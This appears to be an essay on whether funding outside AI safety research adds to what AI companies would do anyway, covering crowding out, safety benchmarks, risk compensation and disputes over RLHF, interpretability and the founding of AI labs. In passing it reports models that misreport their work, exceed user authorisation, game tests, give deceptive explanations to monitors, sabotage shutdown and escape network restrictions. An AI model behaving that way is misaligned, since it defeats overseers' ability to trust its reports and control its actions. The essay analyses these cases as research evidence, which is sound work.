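In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that Astra was more deceptive in tests than its predecessor, sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and went beyond what users had authorised. These faults also made Astra a worse product, because OpenAI had designed it to handle complex tasks with less human help, and few customers would hand a long task to an agent that might misreport the result.

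Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* also reports that Astra had become less likely to stop before finishing a task. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep an agent within its permitted scope while still letting it overcome obstacles. OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong. An outside group studying how to make agents report routine work honestly is therefore doing work that OpenAI already has strong reasons to fund.

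Other decisions that year also slowed companies down. OpenAI paused training that involved outside tools for its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its network restrictions. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first large stage of building a model, to strengthen security. Either company may have acted out of concern for its business or for the world.

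Motive affects crowding out less than one might expect. The contributors Bergstrom and colleagues studied value the public good itself, yet still give less when others give more. Motive matters more to how a company uses the money it saves. If Anthropic's leaders care about humanity and have good judgement, saving them money could even be a benefit.

There is also evidence that companies leave important work undone. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises an Axios report that cited more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside OpenAI and Anthropic. According to this summary, many employees doubted that their strongest models were safe to release, and some wanted training to stop. One worry was that reinforcement learning, which rewards models for passing tests, can teach them to game the tests. Another was that the most advanced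 internal models gave deceptive explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees feared that executives would put profits before safety, though Anthropic said it might hold back a release even when that was costly.

These doubts are compatible with the claim that companies fund safety up to its commercial return, because that level may be far too low. In the example of the four jobs, the $8 million job could be the one that prevents a catastrophe. The doubts are harder to reconcile with the claim that the companies would fund most outside work anyway. A company earns money from a model whose explanations satisfy customers and loses money only if somebody finds out that the explanations are false, so it has a weaker incentive to look for deception that nobody has noticed.

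### Safety that comes with scale

Companies could also make some safety research unnecessary without funding any, if more capable models are safer anyway. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how often this happens. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability and calculated the single weighted combination that best captured the differences between the models. This "capabilities score" accounted for about 71% of the variation. They then compared it with the same models' scores on tests that researchers describe as measuring safety. A correlation of 100% means that both rank the models in the same order, and −100% means that they rank them in opposite orders:

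| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people tend to prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resists prompts that people wrote to get round a model's safeguards | −31% |
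| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer a user prefers | −67% |
| WMDP (biology) | Lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −88% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability. They called presenting a gain in capabilities as progress on safety "safetywashing", and noted that researchers have an incentive to do this when they apply for grants. They advised safety researchers to leave problems that larger models will probably solve and work on ones that will remain or get worse. A donor can likewise ask whether larger models will probably solve a problem, to judge whether progress on it would happen anyway.

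A company that can afford a larger model can also afford more safety training, so these correlations may partly reflect safety work. Safety training can't fully explain them, because TruthfulQA also had a 70% correlation among base models, which haven't yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The choice of measure can matter even more. Calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, had a 96% correlation with accuracy on one common measure and 20% on another. A donor who looked only at the higher figure would wrongly conclude that calibration will improve without dedicated work as models become more accurate.

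Later studies give little reason to expect safety in general to improve with scale. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measured accuracy separately from honesty, meaning whether a model under pressure still states what it believes. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87% with accuracy and −60% with honesty. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, calibration tended to improve with scale, some properties got worse, and many hardly changed or showed no clear trend.

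*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared models' general knowledge with their behaviour as agents. Among about 20 models, those with more knowledge were better at completing customer-service tasks (a correlation of 0.60) but worse at avoiding blackmail and information leaks in fictional scenarios (−0.44). In an expanded comparison of 40 models, the second correlation shrank to −0.16, and the data were insufficient to establish whether the difference was real. Models with similar knowledge also differed in safety depending on their developer. *aiXamine* (2026) likewise attributes a model's safety mainly to the choices its developer makes after pretraining, with smaller gains from size once a model passes about 4 billion parameters.

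Somebody has to do the safety work, and it may well be the developer. But if commercial pressure pushed every company to the same standard, models of similar ability should be about equally safe. They differ, which suggests that some companies do much less safety work than others. Outside research could add a good deal at the companies that do less, even if it only replaces work at the most careful ones.

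### Whether companies really cut back

The claim that companies do less when others do more has the least evidence behind it. Whether a company does less depends partly on how it sets its budget. In the example of the four jobs, the company considers each job separately and stops when the next one wouldn't be profitable. Suppose it instead gives its safety team $30 million for the year. If a nonprofit does one of the team's three jobs, the team can spend the spare $10 million on the fourth. The nonprofit has done a job the company would have done anyway, but the total still rises by one job. Over several years, the company might notice that its team has moved on to less profitable work and reduce the budget.

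Outside work can also lead a company to do more safety work. Palisade Research's finding that o3 sometimes sabotaged attempts to shut it down gave OpenAI a problem to explain and possibly fix. A new training method may require engineers to adapt it to each company's models. In such cases s is negative, and ten units of outside work add more than ten units to the total.

A company can also offset safety work without cutting its safety budget, by building or releasing more dangerous models. *Notes on risk compensation* compares this with drivers who respond to safer cars by driving more dangerously. The effect depends on who acts first. If a company has already fixed its plans when outsiders make its model safer, the whole improvement remains. If outsiders act first, the company can take the improvement into account when it decides how far to push capabilities. In practice, companies and researchers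 keep responding to each other with delays, so both cases partly apply.

The essay models the second case. Let S be the amount of outside safety work and C the level of capabilities the company chooses. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so it falls with capabilities and rises with safety work. The company gets C + k if it avoids a catastrophe and nothing otherwise, where k is the value it puts on life without advanced AI. The company does best by choosing C = S − k. If k is 10 and S is 20, it chooses C = 10, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 61%. If outsiders double S to 40, it chooses C = 30, and the chance falls to 47%.

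That result depends on the company always gaining from more capabilities. If it had no use for C above 10, doubling the safety work would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 61% to 78%. The essay suggests that aviation has been in both situations. The first aeroplanes were so dangerous that hardly anyone would fly in them, so making them safer led to more flights and more crashes. Once flying was common, airlines had little to gain from flying recklessly, and further safety work greatly reduced the risk of each flight.

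AI companies still seem to gain a lot from more capable models, so their situation is closer to that of the early aeroplanes. The Astra case fits this account well. OpenAI held Astra back because it failed safety tests, so research that helps its successor pass will also help OpenAI release that successor. Whether that is good depends on how well the tests measure the danger, and the worst case is work that makes a model look much safer but does little to reduce the danger.

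### What outsiders add even if a company would have done the work

If a company would have done the same work later, outsiders who do it now still bring the benefits forward. They may also do it better or worse than the company would have. Suppose each unit of outside work is worth q units of the company's work and displaces s units of it. Ten units of outside work then add the equivalent of 10(q − s) units of company work. With complete crowding out (s = 1), they add 5 units if q is 1.5 but subtract 3 if q is 0.7. Company researchers often have better access to the newest models, so outsiders may not always do better.

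Supporters of the replacement argument still want people who care about existential risk to join company safety teams, because someone who only wants good scores may hide a problem and leave the model deceptive. Similarly, when critics urge safety staff to resign, people often reply that the typical replacement would be slightly less competent and much less worried about the risks.

Companies also withhold some of their findings. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, a former OpenAI employee describes policy, communications and legal staff searching papers for anything unflattering. Most of the comments from outside the research team were about appearances, and researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. The employee's account may not be typical, but a company has less reason than a nonprofit to publish bad news about the company's product.

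Publishing safety work can preserve much of its value even when companies cut their own safety work in response. Suppose three of five companies would each have developed the same safeguard in private, but cancel their projects after a nonprofit publishes it first. Those three still get the safeguard, and the other two now have it as well. However, the three companies may spend the money they save on capabilities, which counts against the nonprofit's project.

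A second test is useful if it is independent of the first, because it can catch what the first one misses. Suppose a company's test misses a dangerous tendency 20% of the time, and so does an outside group's. If their mistakes are unrelated, both tests miss it only 4% of the time. If the company cancels its own test because the outside group is running one, the chance of missing the tendency goes back up to 20%. The chance also stays close to 20% if both groups use the same method and make the same mistakes. Replication is therefore most useful when the second group does something differently, and a donor can ask the group what it will do differently.

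### Warning signs

Another version of the argument covers governments and the public as well as companies. When AI systems fail visibly, people worry and put more effort into safety. That effort prevents failures, so people relax and the effort falls again. If a donor pays to prevent visible failures, people worry less, and the donor's work replaces work that others would have done. People may also relax while safety is still far too low, particularly if models learn to hide their bad behaviour.

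The events of 2026 give this argument some support. Rai reports that after the summer's incidents, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures. If better safeguards had prevented the Hugging Face break-in, they might have made that call later or not at all.

How much safety work donors add depends on how other people respond to failures. Suppose there would be 30 visible failures a year with no safety work, each unit of work prevents half a failure, and each failure that still happens prompts four units of work. There would then be 10 failures and 40 units of work a year. If donors fund 10 more units, failures fall to 8.3 and the work they prompt falls to 33.3 units, so the total rises to 43.3. The donors have added 3.3 units, a third of what they paid for. They would add nothing only if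 people kept adjusting their efforts until failures returned to a fixed number that they tolerate.

Governments don't reliably act on warnings, as their poor response to the panels that followed the 2009 flu pandemic shows. The argument's supporters accept that governments respond slowly and unevenly, and that the response may be too weak or too strong. If a donor lets a failure happen in the hope that it will lead to a new law, the law could still fail to pass.

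Nobody can choose the size of a failure that serves as a warning. In 2026 an OpenAI model accessed an Australian health system's database, and it would be unfair to let the patients in such a database be harmed as a warning to others. The argument for allowing failures also no longer works once an AI system is capable of taking control, because people might have no chance to respond. These seem strong enough reasons not to oppose ordinary safety work for the sake of more warnings.

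The argument supports exposing failures before they do harm. For example, an outside group can alarm lawmakers by showing in a test that a model will deceive its users, before it deceives anyone. Even then, the company may fix only that fault, and the public may relax too soon.

### Overlap among nonprofits

Nonprofits can also replace each other's work. Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, complains that AI safety policy groups hold similar views on many issues and work in much the same way, with many doing some research, publicising it and then lobbying policymakers. Leicht traces this to the small circle that took AI risk seriously early on, and to the few funders who decided which organisations to start and which successful models to copy.

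His main concern is that these groups share political risks. When safety advocates backed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate frontier AI, the effort backfired and hurt most safety organisations, including those that had been more cautious. Politicians who see the groups as a single movement will blame all of them for one group's mistake. Similarly, when ten research teams rely on one approach, an eleventh team using it adds nothing.

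Leicht wants some groups to specialise in research and others in public campaigning, so that a provocative campaign doesn't damage the reputation of neutral experts. He also wants some organisations that are clearly Republican and others that ally with trade unions, and he thinks they should disagree in public. A group concerned with labour or national security could raise money from donors who would never support a general AI safety organisation, so it would be less likely to take a grant that would otherwise go to another safety group.

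Leicht acknowledges that the unified approach worked well at first, when few policymakers knew about AI risk. Some overlap is still useful, because two groups with the same message can meet twice as many legislators, and if one closes, the other may not have the staff to take over its meetings. A donor who finds two similar policy groups still needs to check whether each reaches people the other doesn't.

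Technical research has some of the same problem. Transformer reports that safety research concentrates on a few clusters of ideas, and that researchers in natural language processing complain about newcomers to interpretability who "reinvent" existing methods. Reinventing a method takes as much effort as replicating a result but teaches less, because researchers who don't know about the earlier work can't compare their findings with it.

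### Research that AI systems may soon do

AI systems could also end up doing the work that safety researchers are doing now. Suppose a team will finish a new safety test at the end of 2027, and AI systems would otherwise produce an equally good one 18 months later. The team's work then adds 18 months of use. If AI systems would produce the test only three months later, the team's work is worth a sixth as much. On this view, a student who starts a four-year project now may finish it long after AI systems become able to do it in a day.

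Progress in mathematics makes this a serious possibility. Daily Sabah reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, long one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. It also reports that an unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Models that can do this can probably also do much safety research, especially when it consists of running experiments and improving a clear score.

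But mathematicians can check a proof without trusting its author. A report that a new model is honest is much harder to check, and the employees who spoke to Axios said that the most advanced models were already giving misleading explanations of their own reasoning. Companies that hand safety research to such models need ways to tell good work from work that only looks good. People have to develop the first of these methods before they can trust the models to develop more.

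The prospect of automation therefore makes some research less valuable and some more urgent. A person-year spent on routine experiments would add very little if AI systems did the equivalent of 100,000 person-years in 2028. A person-year spent on checking AI-written research could improve how people use all of that later work. Some independent researchers want to build their own systems for automated safety research so that AI companies don't control all of it. Anthropic already has people working on such systems, and companies usually have the best models first, but an independent group could choose questions that a company would rather avoid.

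### Work that companies have little reason to fund

The replacement argument applies least to work that doesn't help any one company sell its products, such as highly theoretical research. A theory of how agents form goals might be useful to every developer, and might matter only for systems much more powerful than today's. No company can keep most of the benefit, so none has much reason to fund it. By contrast, a company that stops its chatbot from making racist remarks gets most of the benefit itself.

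AI companies also don't need methods for verifying a treaty, such as a way for one government to check that another's data centres are obeying a limit on training. Governments might need these methods and could pay for them, however, so a donor should ask whether they are likely to do so in time. AI companies are even less likely to fund advocacy for strict laws, since the laws would restrict them.

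Work that nobody else would do is not necessarily worth doing. A theory may turn out to be irrelevant to the AI systems that people build, in which case it achieves nothing. Research on today's models may still be the better choice if it is much more likely to work and companies would do only half of it anyway.

Advocates also face a different kind of crowding out, because AI companies can respond with more lobbying. Suppose donors spend $10 million on a campaign and the companies respond with $10 million of lobbying that is half as persuasive per dollar. The campaign then has the same effect as a $5 million campaign without opposition. If the companies spend $20 million, their lobbying cancels out the campaign.

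Supporters of advocacy reply that the companies would at least have $20 million less to spend on other things. They also expect to be more persuasive, because the public distrusts technology companies and because they believe the facts support their case. Extra lobbying probably has diminishing returns, so the companies may not be able to offset a large campaign however much they spend. These are plausible reasons to think advocacy keeps some of its value, but they don't show how much. The timing of the money also matters, because a group that already has a draft law and contacts in government when the next serious incident happens may achieve more in a month than in the previous several years, and a company can't easily undo that by hiring lobbyists afterwards.

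## Three disputed cases: human-feedback training, interpretability and the founding of AI companies

Well-informed people still disagree about whether some of the best-known work in AI safety helped, made no difference or did harm, even though counterfactual impact should be easier to judge in hindsight. An action has negative counterfactual impact if the world would have been better without it. Safety researchers run this risk because a method that makes a model behave better often makes it easier to sell, and the revenue can speed up work on more dangerous models.

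### How RLHF works

Some goals, such as a good backflip, are easy to recognise but hard to define in a formula. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of very short clips and asking which was better. A separate neural network, the reward model, learned to predict the person's choices by giving each clip a score, and the robot learned to move in ways that earned high scores. About an hour of human time was enough because the reward model scored most of the robot's attempts.

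If the reward model gives clip A a score of a and clip B a score of b, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is e^a ÷ (e^a + e^b). With scores of 2 and 1, that is 73%. If the person picks B, training lowers A's score relative to B's.

OpenAI later used the same method on language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT. It first trained GPT-3 to imitate human-written answers, then trained a reward model on people's preferences between answers, and finally used reinforcement learning to make GPT-3 produce answers that the reward model scored more highly. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, also used RLHF.

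Other researchers had been learning rewards from human preferences for years. Christiano and colleagues write that they followed the same basic approach as two earlier papers, from 2012 and 2014, and that their main contribution was making it work with deep learning on much harder tasks. Someone else would probably have taken that step eventually, but it is much less clear when.

### Christiano's defence

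Paul Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano 2023), eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. He thinks the simplest plausible way to align an AI system is to have people judge its actions and train it to do what they rate highly. He expected problems with this approach, because people can't always tell whether an action will turn out well, and a model might behave well only until it is strong enough to resist correction.

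He wanted to work on those problems, and one possible fix was debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a human judge decide. But before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought that training on human judgements was impractically expensive, so they weren't interested in how it might fail later. He hoped that a working version would change their minds. It would also let people study real failures and provide much of the machinery that debate needs.

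Christiano doubts that the work did much harm, because he thinks others would have adopted RLHF, or something as good, once it mattered commercially. John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, had experience in reinforcement learning and turned to language models after seeing GPT-3. Christiano thinks Schulman would obviously have done something similar without the earlier work, and that training a model to imitate good conversations would have worked nearly as well.

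He makes what he calls a wild guess that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent while he was at OpenAI, and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He also guesses that he was among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not the top ten.

The criticism he finds most compelling is that the work came too early to be much use. Most of the follow-up research didn't work well on models of GPT-3's size. He had expected debate to start giving interesting results on fairly small models, but was wrong by a factor of about 100. Safety researchers could therefore have left RLHF to others and spent the time on approaches that worked at a smaller scale.

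### ChatGPT and the race

ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its release. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red", and City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round* reports that chief executive Sundar Pichai moved several teams onto AI. One critic, replying to Christiano, said that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and attributed most of ChatGPT's success to it. The critic compared ChatGPT's effect to an extra $10 billion of investment in making AI more capable.

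The critic also doubted that anyone else was about to build it. By the critic's count, about 18 months passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and no other capabilities-focused company set up an RLHF pipeline in that time. Anthropic had one, but the critic excluded it because many of the same people had moved there from OpenAI. GPT-3 actually came out in mid-2020, so the gap was closer to two and a half years, which strengthens the argument.

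However, Google DeepMind did have a pipeline. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) presented Sparrow, an RLHF chatbot, two months before ChatGPT came out. People rated Sparrow's answers and tried to make it break particular rules, such as a ban on threatening statements, succeeding in 8% of attempts.

Sparrow is poor evidence that RLHF would have appeared without the OpenAI team. The critic had asked for an example from people with no connection to Christiano's work, but one of Sparrow's authors, Geoffrey Irving, had started OpenAI's work on training language models with RLHF before moving to DeepMind, and DeepMind researchers had helped write the 2017 paper. Glaese and colleagues also note that Google's LaMDA and Meta's BlenderBot 3 used no reinforcement learning.

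But ChatGPT may not have needed RLHF to succeed. Christiano thinks it became popular mostly because its chat interface was free and convenient, and because few people had noticed how much language models had improved. He thinks they would have noticed by the time GPT-4 came out, if not before.

Schulman partly agrees. In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether outsiders could have made ChatGPT by fine-tuning OpenAI's models. He thought they could have got "pretty close" with access to GPT-3.5 if they had asked people to correct its answers, trained it on the corrections and repeated this several times. He did not think a single round of training on human-written answers would have been enough. This supports Christiano's view that there was an alternative, but Schulman also said the alternative would have been difficult and somewhat like reinforcement learning.

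Two OpenAI models from 2022 offer a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on examples that people had written or rated highly, and text-davinci-003 with RLHF. Christiano thought the second model was a real but modest improvement on the first. The critic pointed instead to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which behaved so badly in early 2023 that the critic considered it commercially unviable. Microsoft may have trained Sydney without RLHF, but that was a guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

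Both could be right about the models they had in mind. RLHF might improve a typical answer only slightly but prevent many of the worst ones, and a company deciding whether to release a chatbot may worry most about the worst answers. An average score would then understate RLHF's importance.

Pichai later said that "in a different world" Google would have launched its own chatbot "maybe a few months down the line" (Fortune, 2025), though he has an obvious reason to say that Google was close behind. He also said that the product still had problems and that people wouldn't have accepted it from Google at the time. If he is right about the timing, ChatGPT brought the race forward by months rather than years, though Google might have needed RLHF to fix the product's problems.

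The dispute narrowed once Christiano and the critic compared numbers. The critic had put total AI investment at $200–500 billion, so an extra $10 billion was an increase of only 2–5%, which Christiano was happy to accept. They then estimated how much ChatGPT's release had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people:

| | Christiano | Critic |
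|---|---|---|
| How much sooner AGI comes because of ChatGPT's release | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |
| Share of ChatGPT's impact due to RLHF | Small, because supervised training would have done nearly as well | At least half |

By the critic's figures, RLHF therefore brought AGI forward by at least 4–8 weeks. The critic's estimate is higher partly because the critic expected much of the new money to go directly to AGI, and thought this made the money three to five times as harmful as other AI investment. The critic also worried that competition between Google and Microsoft would make AI harder to regulate.

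### Redundant or harmful

Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because others would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable and profitable. Christiano replied that "doing things sooner and in a different way matters". By the commenter's reasoning, a company that scaled up language models would also have no effect on AI progress, since somebody else would have done it later. And if RLHF did speed up AI, that harm still has to be weighed against its benefits.

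This is a good answer to the dilemma, but it doesn't show that the work was beneficial. When research brings a method forward, its harms may arrive sooner too. Suppose having RLHF a month earlier produces 1 unit of benefit for safety and 2 units of harm from faster AI development. Work that brings RLHF forward by six months then has a net effect of 6 × (1 − 2) = −6, while work that is harder to replace, and brings it forward by two years, has a net effect of −24.

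Developing RLHF early can do net good if it brings the benefits forward by more than the harms. On Christiano's account, safety researchers got the method long before companies needed it, and companies would have developed it themselves soon after they needed it. If the benefits came 24 months early and the harms only three, and each month of harm counts twice as much as a month of benefit, the net effect is 24 − 6 = 18. A critic could reply that safety researchers had to wait for larger models to make much use of RLHF, while companies got a profitable method long before they would have found it themselves. With six months of benefits and 18 months of harms, the net effect is 6 − 36 = −30. Christiano and the critic can therefore agree about how good and how bad RLHF is and still disagree about whether he should have worked on it.

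Christiano's phrase "in a different way" suggests another possible benefit. He thinks RLHF is cleaner and more flexible than the methods companies might otherwise have used, because developers can change what the reward model rewards. If companies would have adopted a cruder method and kept using it, the benefit of RLHF could last long after they would have made chatbots polite by other means.

The critic also complained that RLHF's defenders had changed their argument. Before ChatGPT, some had said the work was valuable because it probably wouldn't happen otherwise. As the critic remembered it, Christiano had also doubted that RLHF would matter much commercially, reasoning that if it did, more capabilities researchers would already be working on it. Christiano replied that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually.

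No matter who remembers those conversations correctly, the inference about capabilities researchers was bad. Few of them worked on RLHF before 2022, yet it turned out to be very useful commercially. So the neglect of a safety method doesn't show that it has no commercial use, because companies may not have noticed it yet.

They did notice RLHF. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, a comment written soon after OpenAI published InstructGPT, predicted that even people who cared only about capabilities would be interested, because a much smaller model could now perform as well as a larger one. OpenAI listed the 2017 RLHF result among its foundational results on the company's tenth anniversary.

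Since then, developers have replaced much of the human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that AI judges now often choose between answers instead of people, which is cheaper but can pass on the judges' biases. In maths and programming, developers can instead reward a model only when a checker confirms that its answer is correct. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that this doesn't work for tasks whose results are hard to check. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published recipe for training a chat model, still includes an RLHF stage, which takes its prompts from a collection of human comparisons but uses another model for all the scoring.

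These changes somewhat support the view that developers would have found another way. Rewards for checkable answers resemble older reinforcement learning, which trained programs on game scores, so they could plausibly have appeared without RLHF. AI judges are weaker evidence because they mostly replace human judges in the same method.

Settling the dispute would require knowing when a company with no connection to the OpenAI team would have released an equally good chatbot, and nobody can find this out because every company could read the 2017 paper. But researchers could test part of the disagreement by taking a model about as capable as GPT-3.5, training one copy with RLHF and another with repeated supervised training on the same budget, and asking users to provoke both. If the copy trained without RLHF did about as well, Christiano would be right that RLHF wasn't essential to ChatGPT.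 If it behaved like Sydney, the critic's case would be much stronger.

### Interpretability

The argument over interpretability is mostly about whether safety researchers made a difference, since hardly anyone blames them for starting a race. In a 2026 forum discussion, a sceptic argued that AI companies would have funded the research anyway because customers don't want a black box. Critch's 2020 forecast for the field supports this view.

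Others credit people worried about AI risk with starting interpretability research. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability", which means working out what computations happen inside a model, and did more than almost anyone to found the field. He was doing this kind of work years before AI companies sold chatbots, and later co-founded Anthropic. Chatbot customers can't have paid for that early research, so safety-minded researchers probably did start the field earlier than it would otherwise have started.

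It is harder to say whether safety researchers also changed what the field studies. Companies have less incentive to look for deception that nobody has noticed, so research on models' hidden goals may owe more to safety researchers than the rest of the field does.

One participant in the discussion quickly searched for citations of each company's recent interpretability papers and compared them with ratings of the companies' safety practices. Anthropic and Google DeepMind came first, followed by OpenAI, with everyone else far behind. If companies did this research mainly because of customers, one might expect OpenAI to lead, since it had the most popular chatbot. The search was crude and missed some of Anthropic's work, but the result fits the view that the beliefs of a company's staff matter.

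Supporters also cite an experiment in which researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, failed. Two of the successful teams used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The third wasn't allowed to use them and searched the training data instead. The experiment is therefore good evidence that interpretability tools can help, but weaker evidence that auditors need them.

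Investors have funded interpretability companies such as Goodfire, which shows that there is now commercial demand for interpretability. That demand might not have appeared without a decade of earlier research, because customers learned what to ask for from some of it.

We don't know why each company decided to pay for its interpretability team. Budgets, hiring proposals and customer requests would show whether managers expected the team's work to make money or were persuaded by staff who feared misaligned AI. Much of this evidence probably exists on paper, unlike the facts about RLHF. Companies have little reason to publish it, but a researcher could interview former managers and ask large customers which interpretability tools they have requested.

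### The charge that safety advocates started the race

The most serious charge of negative impact is that people who feared AGI helped create the companies now racing to build it. Marginal Revolution's *EA, AI, and the rationality community* (2023) cites the view of Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, that effective altruists and others concerned with alignment played a substantial role in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably had "a quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines". The blog's author, the economist Tyler Cowen, was impressed by this influence and viewed it much more favourably.

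Hagey (2025) reports in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution* that Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, inspired one of DeepMind's founders and helped put the company in touch with Thiel, an investor. Remmelt (2023) reports in *What did AI Safety's specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* that Jaan Tallinn invested in DeepMind early on, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz and the cryptocurrency exchange FTX invested in Anthropic, with FTX putting in $500 million.

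Fear of AGI also gave people a reason to start competitors. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted by Windows Central, says OpenAI's founders did not trust DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with the power that AGI would bring. Astral Codex Ten's *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* recounts that some of OpenAI's safety researchers then left to start Anthropic, which they presented as a more safety-conscious alternative. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) accuses people who warn of extinction of doing their best to accelerate the technology.

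henryaj, in *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, extends the charge from money to research. Effective altruists were among the first to work out scaling laws, which predict how much a language model improves as it gets larger. These laws made it less risky to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, wanted to use all 10,000 of the chips in a new Microsoft supercomputer to train what became GPT-3, although many colleagues were sceptical. henryaj compares this unfavourably with the physicist Leo Szilard, who at first kept his ideas about nuclear chain reactions quiet, but admits that all of it might have happened anyway.

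There is decent evidence that others weren't about to do the same. Altman recalled that AGI was far outside the mainstream in 2014 and that people were afraid even to talk to him about it (Fortune, 2025). Google had the money, and its researchers had invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, but the company decided not to scale up such models aggressively. Schulman told Patel that even he wasn't fully convinced until GPT-3.

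Because so few people took AGI seriously, those who did could strongly influence who tried to build it. This neglect made early safety work look valuable, but it also made it easier for safety advocates to do harm by accident. One participant in a forum debate concluded that this danger is now smaller, since AI companies no longer need anyone to tell them that AGI is possible. Another replied that safety-minded people still contribute an unusually large share of the new ideas about how to build advanced AI.

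Defenders doubt that the companies depended on safety advocates as much as the charge implies. The researchers who invented the transformer had no connection to alignment, and neither did OpenAI's first work on training it to predict text. Someone else might have given Elon Musk a different reason to fund a rival to DeepMind, such as preventing a monopoly. One commenter said the grant to OpenAI was probably Open Philanthropy's best, taking into account what would have happened without it. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which one 2026 estimate put at about $37.8 billion.

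That money counts in favour of founding Anthropic, but it can't compensate for a much higher risk of extinction. The companies' concern for safety also hasn't kept out less cautious rivals. henryaj notes that a Chinese company has released an open model nearly as good as one of Anthropic's best, at a fraction of the price, and suspects that American efforts helped provoke the race.

### Manheim's history without them

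David Manheim, who criticised competitive counterfactual reasoning in the debate over Shapley values, has imagined a history in which nobody took AI risk seriously and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic never existed. In his story, researchers still invent the transformer, but they use it for translation and nobody talks about general intelligence. Google, Microsoft and Chinese companies quietly sell language models to businesses, which use them in back offices around 2025.

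These companies see little reason to spend money on human preference data. When customers complain about a model's mistakes, vendors sell them "explainability plugins" that invent plausible reasons for its answers. People eventually apply something like RLHF, but they call it "variance control" and use it to reduce complaints.

Meanwhile chips keep improving, so when companies finally discover that larger models work much better, they can scale up very quickly. By 2027 they have built models far more powerful than anything the public knows about. Safety begins to look urgent only once businesses have handed over much of their work to AI systems. Because progress in this history starts later but is faster by the end, there is less time to fix problems.

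Christiano makes a similar argument about slowing AI down. If companies hold back for a few years, they can catch up quickly later because their spending starts low. He would rather the first training runs for transformative AI cost $10 billion than $1 billion, since a company that already spends a lot has less room to increase its spending suddenly.

Manheim says his story isn't evidence. It is still useful, because people who blame safety advocates often imagine the same world with AI arriving later, and forget that the companies building it then might care less about safety. But his story removes more than the critics' charge requires. It has no safety movement at all, and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two prominent computer scientists, never worry about AI. The critics could instead imagine a world where Yudkowsky and Bostrom still publish their warnings and researchers still study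 alignment, but nobody who agrees with them funds or founds an AI company. In that world, the race might start later, with more safety research already done.

Historians could learn something about when scaling would have begun without OpenAI. Google, Microsoft and Baidu presumably have records of how large a language model they were planning to train before they saw GPT-3. If one of them had already budgeted for a model of GPT-3's size in 2021, OpenAI and its supporters brought scaling forward by perhaps a year. If none had, the effect was probably larger. The records are private, though a court case or a retired executive could make some of them public. But historians could not learn from any record how careful the companies would have been without OpenAI, and whether the advocates' impact was good or bad depends on that as much as on the date.

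## Why small research impact is hard to measure

Well-informed people still disagree about the effects of RLHF and the founding of OpenAI, even though those effects were large. Most safety projects are much smaller, such as a paper, a training course or a year of a researcher's salary. Several obstacles make it hard to find out what they achieved.

### The obstacles

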